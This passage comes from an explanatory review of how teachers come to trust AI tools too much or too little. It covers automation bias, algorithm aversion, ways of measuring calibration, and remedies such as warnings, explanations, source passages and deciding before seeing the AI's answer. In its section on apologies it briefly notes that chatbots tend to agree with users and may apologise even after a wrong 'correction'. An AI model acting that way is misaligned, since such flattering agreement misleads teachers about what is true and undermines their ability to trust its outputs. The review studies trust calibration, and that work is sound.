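The extra work of entering the right number made participants reject fewer suggestions. They let more errors through but wrongly rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy was about the same or slightly higher (68% against 66%). This trade-off may differ for a teacher. Rejecting a wrong quiz answer means finding the right one, and perhaps writing a new question, while needlessly double-checking a correct answer takes only a minute.

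Among the 1,230 participants who had completed a survey on AI and automation about a week before the task, those who were more sceptical of AI overlooked fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. Scepticism may not be the cause, because sceptical people may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they read. Still, the result is evidence against a general claim that distrust does not make people vigilant. The Greek teachers could have been deferential on average even if the most sceptical among them caught the most errors.

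Participants caught some kinds of error much more often than others. They caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but just 31% of errors they could detect only by applying the rules for what should count as a company's emissions. A flawed explanation in a lesson plan resembles the last kind, because the teacher has nothing to compare it with and has to understand the topic to notice the flaw. A wrong year that the teacher can check against a textbook is more like the first two.

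Three wrong suggestions at the start had no meaningful effect on how people judged the next seven. The offer of a bonus didn't help either. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may have held strong prior views of AI, or may have judged each table afresh. Some may also not have realised that the first three suggestions were wrong.

### How deference and aversion can coexist

Much of the apparent conflict between studies of automation bias (relying too much on a tool) and algorithm aversion (relying on it too little) comes from differences in what people had seen the tool do and what they then had to decide.

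The Greek teachers knew only that the mark came from an AI grading system and had seen none of its other marks. In the main aversion experiments, people saw 10 or 15 of an algorithm's forecasts beside the true results before choosing whether to rely on its next ones. The teachers had no such evidence about their particular tool, so they could judge it only by general ideas about machines, such as that they are strict and consistent. Teachers might defer to the AI label less as they see more wrong marks. That would fit the Colleague AI pilot in Washington State, where teachers saw inconsistent scores in their own classes and often ignored or changed them.

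Beck and colleagues found that three wrong suggestions in a row early on did not make people more wary, which seems to contradict this. But their participants could check each number against a table on the screen, and they could not choose to do the task without the AI. Participants who lost faith in it could only show that by checking harder, whereas a teacher can stop using a chatbot.

The two reactions also depend on whether the person notices the error. The history teacher might stop using the chatbot for timelines after noticing the wrong railway date, but in the same week hand out its worksheet on steelmaking without noticing two false statements about chemistry. A researcher who asked her about timelines would call her averse, while one who checked the worksheet would find automation bias. Parasuraman and Riley's account of disuse fits this, since they attribute disuse mostly to false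 alarms, which operators can hardly avoid noticing.

People's stated opinions of a machine are a poor guide to whether they will follow or ignore it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulation in which a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. The Cameron University students showed the opposite mismatch, praising automated aids but neglecting them in practice. Teachers who say in a survey that they distrust AI grading may therefore still not correct its marks.

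Deference can also make a later loss of trust larger. In the earlier calculation, one error barely changed an experienced user's estimate, based on about 100 checked statements, but sharply lowered a new user's. Suppose a third teacher has also read 100 statements but checked only two, accepting the rest because they looked right. She feels like an experienced user, but her evidence is closer to the new user's. When a parent points out a false statement in one of her worksheets, she has good reason to doubt the others she didn't check, and her trust may fall sharply after seeming secure for months.

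## How training, explanations and design can match trust to accuracy

A good remedy for poorly calibrated trust helps teachers accept more of a tool's correct outputs, reject more of its wrong ones, or both. Many remedies instead raise or lower trust in everything the tool produces, so users accept more correct outputs but also more wrong ones, or reject more of both. Few experiments have measured both how often people accept wrong outputs and how often they reject correct ones, and even fewer have done so with teachers.

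### Measuring calibration

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. *Shiksha Copilot* asked teachers to rate nine statements from 1 to 7, including "As AI tools become common, I will trust them more". An average of 6 would be about right for a tool that almost never makes mistakes and much too high for one that often does, but none of the nine statements concerns the tool's error rate. A high score also doesn't show whether a teacher treats a wrong quiz answer differently from a right one.

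Two rates measure how well a teacher's trust matches a tool's accuracy: the share of correct outputs she accepts and the share of wrong outputs she rejects. Suppose three teachers review the same 100 outputs, 90 correct and 10 wrong.

| Teacher | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Good decisions out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts everything | 90 of 90 (100%) | 0 of 10 (0%) | 90 |
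| Has become wary | 45 of 90 (50%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 54 |
| Discriminates well | 86 of 90 (96%) | 7 of 10 (70%) | 93 |

The teacher who accepts everything makes 90 good decisions without reading any of the material, only three fewer than the teacher who discriminates well. Their scores would look almost the same in a study that reported only overall accuracy. The wary teacher lets only one error through, but she rejects half of the good material and loses much of the time the tool could have saved her.

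Which teacher does best depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If an uncaught error wastes 20 minutes and a needless rejection wastes 2, the three teachers lose 200, 110 and 68 minutes respectively. The wary teacher does better than the discriminating one only if an uncaught error does more than about 20 times as much harm as a needless rejection. That could easily be true of final grades, but probably not of warm-up questions.

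Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates how well a person tells right outputs from wrong ones and how readily she accepts outputs in general. It converts each rate to a *z*-score, a position on a bell curve measured in standard deviations from the middle:

*d′* = *z*(share of correct outputs accepted) − *z*(share of wrong outputs accepted)

The wary teacher accepts 50% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones, so her *d′* is 0 − (−1.28), or about 1.3. The discriminating teacher accepts 96% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones, so hers is about 2.2. A teacher who accepted correct and wrong outputs equally often would score zero, however much she trusted the tool. *Interacting with fallible AI* uses this method in an experiment on telling people to distrust an AI. Participants sorted images without advice in one session and the same images with advice in another,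 so the researchers could account for how well each person did alone.

Ten wrong outputs are too few to judge how reliably one teacher rejects errors. If she rejects 7 of the 10, her true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. Researchers often plant extra errors to get a more precise figure, but this can make the tool less accurate than the ones teachers use.

Researchers can also account for what people already know by recording their first choice before showing them the AI's. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong, so they could tell right answers from wrong ones, but not very well.

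Looking at only one of the two rates can make a harmful change look like a success. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, participants switched to an AI adviser's correct recommendations more often when it was presented as socially intelligent (39.4% of the time, up from 26.3%), but they also switched to its wrong ones more often (32.3%, up from 24.2%). The experiment had more wrong recommendations (1,777) than correct ones (995), so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

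### Warnings before use

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments with students and online participants. People sorted pictures of fictitious tissue samples as diseased or healthy, according to whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI suggested an answer for each of 60 samples and was wrong on 10 of them, always the ones with the same 60–40 split of colours.

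In the first experiment, some participants read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and others read nothing about its accuracy. In the later two experiments, the warning was only that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased.

| Experiment | Wrong advice rejected, no warning | Wrong advice rejected, with warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (175 students) | 71% | 80% ("80% correct"), 87% ("20% wrong") |
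| 2 (198 online participants) | 70% | 83% |
| 3 (165 online participants who had AI advice) | 65% | 68% |

In every group, participants followed correct advice about 98% or 99% of the time. The warnings in the first two experiments therefore made participants less likely to follow incorrect advice without making them less likely to follow correct advice.

The third experiment is less encouraging, because the small difference between its "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups wasn't statistically significant. Vicente and Matute nevertheless recommend stating a tool's error rate rather than its accuracy. A further group that sorted the samples without AI got only 4% of the same cases wrong, so even the warned participants would have done far better alone.

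The task was also so easy that anyone who looked carefully could see the AI's mistakes. A warning may work there by making people look carefully. It can't by itself show a history teacher who doesn't know the chemistry that a statement about steelmaking is false, though it might prompt her to check.

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual short disclaimer with longer explanations of AI's risks among 500 people who were considering AI for health questions. The longer explanations lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations, and by more when they were specifically about health. They did not make participants more confident overall about when to rely on AI, though confidence rose among those who knew more about AI and fell among those who disliked analytical thinking. The study measured attitudes, so it doesn't show whether the lower trust matched AI's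 accuracy better or worse.

Users also seem tired of general disclaimers. The respondents in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), most of whom already knew that AI makes mistakes, disliked phrases such as "AI can make mistakes" and preferred direct instructions such as "double-check for accuracy". This preference doesn't show that direct instructions make people check. Still, a notice such as "check these ten dates" beside a timeline at least gives a teacher a specific task.

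### Explanations

Developers often hope that explaining an AI tool's recommendations will help teachers trust them appropriately. In *The Impact of Explainable AI on Teachers' Trust and Acceptance*, Feldman-Maggor, Cukurova and colleagues showed 41 working chemistry teachers several kinds of explanation. The teachers understood explanations based on the subject better than those based on data. Their understanding, trust and acceptance of the recommendations tended to rise together.

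This is useful to a developer who wants teachers to understand a tool. But trust and acceptance would be correlated whether the recommendations were right or wrong, so the correlation is not evidence that teachers' trust better matched the tool's accuracy.

An explanation can easily raise trust in a wrong output. If the history teacher asks a chatbot why the Stockton and Darlington Railway opened in 1835, it might reply that the line was part of the railway boom of the 1830s. The reply is fluent and fits what she knows about the period, but an explanation of the right date would also do both.

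Suppose 90% of a chatbot's answers are right, and its explanations sound convincing for 95% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones. A convincing explanation then multiplies the odds that an answer is right by only 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, which raises the probability from 90% to 91%. A teacher who thinks a convincing explanation is five times as likely with a right answer as with a wrong one will instead be 98% sure. She becomes more confident in nearly every answer, including 85% of the wrong ones.

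Explanations are much more informative if they tend to expose mistakes. A worked maths solution, for example, lets a teacher check each step. If 90% of a tool's solutions were right, and 95% of the right ones but only 20% of the wrong ones passed that check, a solution that failed would have a 36% chance of being right.

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report both rates from an experiment close to teaching. In the experiment, 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. GPT-4 suggested a verdict, which was right in 16 of every 20 cases. Sometimes participants saw only the verdict, and sometimes they also saw written reasoning or highlighted phrases. The table shows the tutors' results.

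| What the tutors saw | Correct verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts rejected | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict only | 79% | 34% | 70% |
| Verdict and written reasoning | 84% | 25% | 73% |
| Verdict and highlighting | 80% | 35% | 71% |

Written reasoning made the tutors accept more verdicts, both right and wrong. Across both groups of participants, its effect on each acceptance rate was statistically significant, but the improvement in accuracy was not. Based on the tutors' average rates, their *d′* was about 0.4 with the verdict alone and 0.3 with the reasoning, so they became no better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. They also took longer with the reasoning, about 10 seconds per case instead of 6.

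Seeing the AI's reasoning made the tutors 5 percentage points more likely to accept its correct verdicts, but 9 points less likely to reject its wrong ones. Their accuracy rose slightly only because the AI was usually right. At those rates, showing the reasoning would lower accuracy for any tool that was right less than about 64% of the time.

The tutors could have scored 80% by accepting every verdict. This is a reason to trust that tool more, but only for someone who knows its accuracy in advance, which a teacher rarely does. The cases on which GPT-4 failed were also hard for the tutors, who got 52% of them wrong without any AI.

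Other results are more favourable. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, text explanations worked best for participants who had used AI before. They switched to the AI's answer 51.1% of the time when it was right and 36.9% of the time when it was wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low. This might stop some users from rejecting correct answers without encouraging those who already accept too many wrong ones, but a tool would first need a good way to detect low trust.

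### Sources and confidence scores

A source lets a teacher compare the AI's output with something the AI did not write. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by having participants check details that an AI had supposedly taken from three articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs most relevant to each answer, and a third had an explanation written by a language model.

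People who saw the paragraphs judged the answers faster than people who saw the full article, and about as accurately. The AI explanations also saved time, but people who read them missed more errors. The full article may still be safer for complicated answers, such as a list of recommendations.

The participants weren't teachers, and the paragraphs came from the right article. A chatbot, however, may cite a book that doesn't exist or a web page that doesn't support its claim, so a teacher has to open the source and find the relevant sentence. A link that she never opens could make the output look more reliable without helping her check it.

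Confidence scores are meant to show a teacher which statements to check. Suppose 10 of 100 statements are wrong, and a tool marks 20 as doubtful. If those 20 include 8 of the wrong ones, she can find 8 errors by checking them. If the tool had marked 20 at random, she could expect to find only 2, and she might wrongly assume that the other 80 were correct. Earlier studies reviewed by Zhou and colleagues found that showing an AI's uncertainty can bring users' trust closer to its accuracy and reduce overreliance, though the effects of such measures vary between tasks and users.

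A precise-looking number can also distort a teacher's judgment. In *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, Du, Liu and Xian (2026) gave 214 university teachers the same student paper with a fictitious report from an AI detector. Teachers whose report put the paper's AI content at 87% rated its language, logic and overall quality lower than those whose report said 7%. Red highlighting further lowered their ratings of the language. Suspected cheating may justify a lower mark for originality, but the paper's logic was the same whichever report a teacher saw. The experiment shows that teachers respond strongly to such numbers and highlighting, though it didn't test confidence scores on lesson plans or grades.

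### Training and feedback

Most training that researchers have tested on teachers aims to increase trust. In 2022, Nazaretsky and colleagues worked with school science teachers who used an AI tool for assessing students' work. The training explained how the AI makes decisions, particularly compared with human experts, and how it can support teachers rather than replace them. This reduced the teachers' concerns and increased their trust.

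Those teachers' calibration improved if they had been too suspicious of an accurate tool, but worsened if the tool was often wrong. A training programme for calibration should therefore use both correct and faulty outputs, and measure whether teachers get better at telling them apart.

General knowledge about AI doesn't always increase trust. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) describes a study in which people with higher digital literacy tended to trust medical AI more, while those who knew more about AI in particular tended to trust it less.

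People may learn more from running into errors than from hearing about them. In *Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human-GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs* (2026), students spent a semester working with weaker language models, which make more mistakes. Students in the control group trusted AI-generated knowledge the most. Students in every group said they had learned from running into errors, and some began checking AI claims one by one against their course materials. Like the warnings for health users, though, the weaker models may have lowered trust without making students better at telling correct claims from false ones. Students could also wrongly carry their distrust over to a much better model.

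Feedback helps people learn how much to rely on a particular tool. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants discussed questions with an AI, and some then learned whether its advice had been right. Reliance was high from the first question (83% in one experiment), and feedback brought it closer to the level the AI's accuracy justified. Without feedback, by the end the AI still changed people's minds 89% of the time when they had started out unsure and 44% of the time when they had been confident. Reliance fell close to the level of chance only when people were confident of their answer and learned that the AI was consistently unhelpful.

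Teachers seldom learn whether a chatbot's answer was right unless they check it themselves. A training course could give them this feedback with less effort by showing them 50 outputs in their own subject, some of them wrong, and telling them whether each was correct after they have judged it.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Teachers who make a decision before seeing an AI's answer can compare that answer with their own. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) tested this with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. The trainees read classroom scenarios and chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. One group chose before seeing the AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. A second saw the recommendation first, and a third had no AI.

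Half of the 12 recommendations were misleading. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading recommendation mistook the silence for low engagement and suggested calling on students at random. A panel of seven experts had judged which answers were best. The table covers the 148 trainees in the two AI groups who remained after exclusions.

| | Decided first | Saw the AI first |
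| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct recommendation followed completely | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Misleading recommendation copied completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Right answer despite a misleading recommendation | 53.5% | 37.3% |

Deciding before seeing the AI's advice made trainees much less likely to copy it when it was misleading, with little apparent loss when it was correct. On the misleading items, trainees who decided first did about as well as those without AI, while those who saw the AI's advice first did worse than both groups.

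The experiment can't rule out that deciding first made people less likely to follow correct advice. A rough conversion of the statistical interval puts the possible drop at up to 12 percentage points. Such a drop would matter because correct outputs are usually much more common than wrong ones. In the observed figures, deciding first raised accuracy by about 16 points on wrong recommendations and lowered it by 1 point on correct ones. At those rates, it improves overall accuracy if more than about 6% of recommendations are wrong. If the true drop were 12 points, more than 40% would have to be wrong.

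Deciding first is therefore better suited to essay marking, where AI tools often give marks far from a human marker's, than to ordinary facts, which they usually get right. It also suits tasks where a teacher can judge quickly. A teacher who has read an essay can write down a mark in seconds, but if she has to write a lesson plan before asking the chatbot for one, she saves no time. The trainees only had to choose from a list, and their answers affected no real students.

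Asking people to reflect on their decisions may have a similar effect. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students who had to reflect accepted 39.7% of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations, compared with 62.4% for students who used it freely. Both groups still often followed its correct recommendations.

### The right to edit

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that participants were considerably more likely to choose an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even by a small amount. Participants also forecast better as a result, because the algorithm was more accurate than they were.

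Letting people make small adjustments mainly reduces needless rejection. It helped because the participants would otherwise have abandoned a better forecaster, but it could do harm if it persuaded people to use a worse one. Small adjustments also suit forecasts better than facts, because moving a prediction from 60 to 63 may improve it, while a railway date is either right or wrong.

For teachers, control over the output is more a matter of responsibility. *Teachers' trust in AI-powered educational technology*, the paper on the 2022 training, recommends that teachers be able to review, change or override AI recommendations before students see them. Tian and colleagues likewise concluded from their grading pilot that AI tools are productive only if teachers still decide how to interpret the results. But teachers who can edit the output may not correct it fully. The Greek teachers could enter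 any mark, yet they only partly corrected the AI's harsh one.

A larger planned trial could show whether better AI guidance helps with grading. *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026), registered by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, would have 3,000 teachers each mark one piece of real student work. A third would work without AI, a third would use an ordinary chatbot, and a third would use a specially trained assistant. Half of the trained assistants would give fair guidance and half would be systematically harsh. The trial would also vary the student's name to test whether AI reduces or increases bias.

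The researchers could compare the fair and harsh assistants to see whether teachers follow good guidance more than bad. The registry entry, last updated in January 2026, lists the trial as "in development", gives a planned end date of 10 July 2026 and contains no results. According to EducationHQ, the team is also considering research on whether simple, low-cost measures can change how teachers use AI.

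### Apologies and explanations after an error

Most research on repairing trust after a mistake concerns robots. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a review that found mixed results for apologies, denials, promises and explanations. In one experiment with repeated failures, none of the four restored trust to its original level, though the next failure may have come too soon for trust to recover. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) adds that apologies, explanations and promises become less effective as mistakes accumulate. A robot that breaks a promise loses more trust than one that used a simpler repair. A developer who promises teachers that a chatbot will never get a date wrong again therefore risks losing more of their trust if it does.

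*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) studied apologies by chatbots. Users generally preferred apologies that explained the mistake, but they disagreed about which kind was best after a hallucination. Every condition included an apology, so the study can't show whether apologising helped.

Even a successful apology might not bring a teacher's trust closer to the chatbot's accuracy. When the history teacher points out that the railway opened in 1825, the chatbot may apologise politely, but the apology gives the teacher almost no information about whether its next date will be right. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, so a teacher who wrongly "corrected" 1825 to 1835 might get the same apology. Dzindolet and colleagues found that even explaining why an aid might make errors can lead people to rely on it when its accuracy doesn't justify doing so.

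Teachers' trust should recover to the extent that the tool has improved. After a fault, the developer can help by telling teachers which outputs were affected, what changed in the new version, and how often that version still fails. Teachers could then recheck old worksheets and decide whether to trust new ones.

### Materials that someone has already checked

Schools can also match trust to accuracy better by making the output more accurate, for example with approved textbooks and reviewers, as in the *Shiksha Copilot* project in Karnataka. If reviewers remove 8 of the 10 errors in the earlier example, even the teacher who accepts everything passes on only 2, although she has not become any better at spotting errors.

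The Karnataka project was not designed to compare reviewed drafts with unreviewed ones, so it doesn't show how many errors the review prevented. A review also covers only what the reviewers saw, so if a teacher asks the tool to rewrite an approved plan for a younger class, the new version may contain new mistakes. A tool that uses an approved textbook can also misreport it, so it should show the passage it used.

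### A routine for checking AI output

The remedies differ in whom researchers tested them on and in what they changed.

| Remedy | Tested on | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning of errors | Students and online participants | Rejection of wrong outputs rose in two of three experiments |
| Written explanations | Trained tutors and online participants | Acceptance of both correct and wrong outputs rose |
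| Training about how AI works | Science teachers | Trust rose |
| Deciding first | Trainee teachers | Copying of wrong advice fell, with no clear loss on correct advice |
| Source passages | People other than teachers | Checking was faster and about as accurate as with the full text |
| Right to edit | People other than teachers | Use of an accurate algorithm rose |

Teachers can combine the more promising remedies into a routine. How much they should check the output depends on the stakes and on how easily they can verify it.

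| | Easy to verify | Hard to verify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **High stakes** | Answer key for a graded test: check every answer against the textbook | Essay mark: read the essay and write down a mark before looking at the AI's |
| **Low stakes** | Dates in a warm-up exercise: check a few, and all of them if one is wrong | Surprising claim in a topic summary: leave it out, or ask a colleague who knows the subject |

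A teacher should check the output against a source, not against the chatbot's explanation. If the AI's mark is wrong, she should work out the right one from the student's answers, because if she adjusts the AI's mark instead, her new mark may be too close to it.

She can also keep a tally of errors for each type of task. If she checks all 40 statements in a history plan and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 7%. In the earlier calculation of checking time, a full check was worthwhile when the error rate was above about 8%, so one plan without errors would be just enough to justify lighter checks on similar plans. If she checks only 20 statements and finds no errors, the rate could still be as high as 14%. These figures assume that errors are independent and that she would notice every one. She should start a new tally when the developer changes the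 model, and she can't use her history tally to judge the tool's accuracy in chemistry.

Only parts of this routine have experimental support. Yan's trainees decided first on multiple-choice questions about teaching, not on real essays. The evidence that source passages work better than AI explanations comes from people who weren't teachers. Sorting tasks by stakes and ease of verification, reworking a wrong mark from scratch and keeping a tally are reasonable inferences from the evidence but untested as remedies for teachers. Researchers could test the whole routine by teaching it to half of a group of working teachers, planting errors in everyone's AI-written materials, and recording both rates and the minutes each teacher spent checking.
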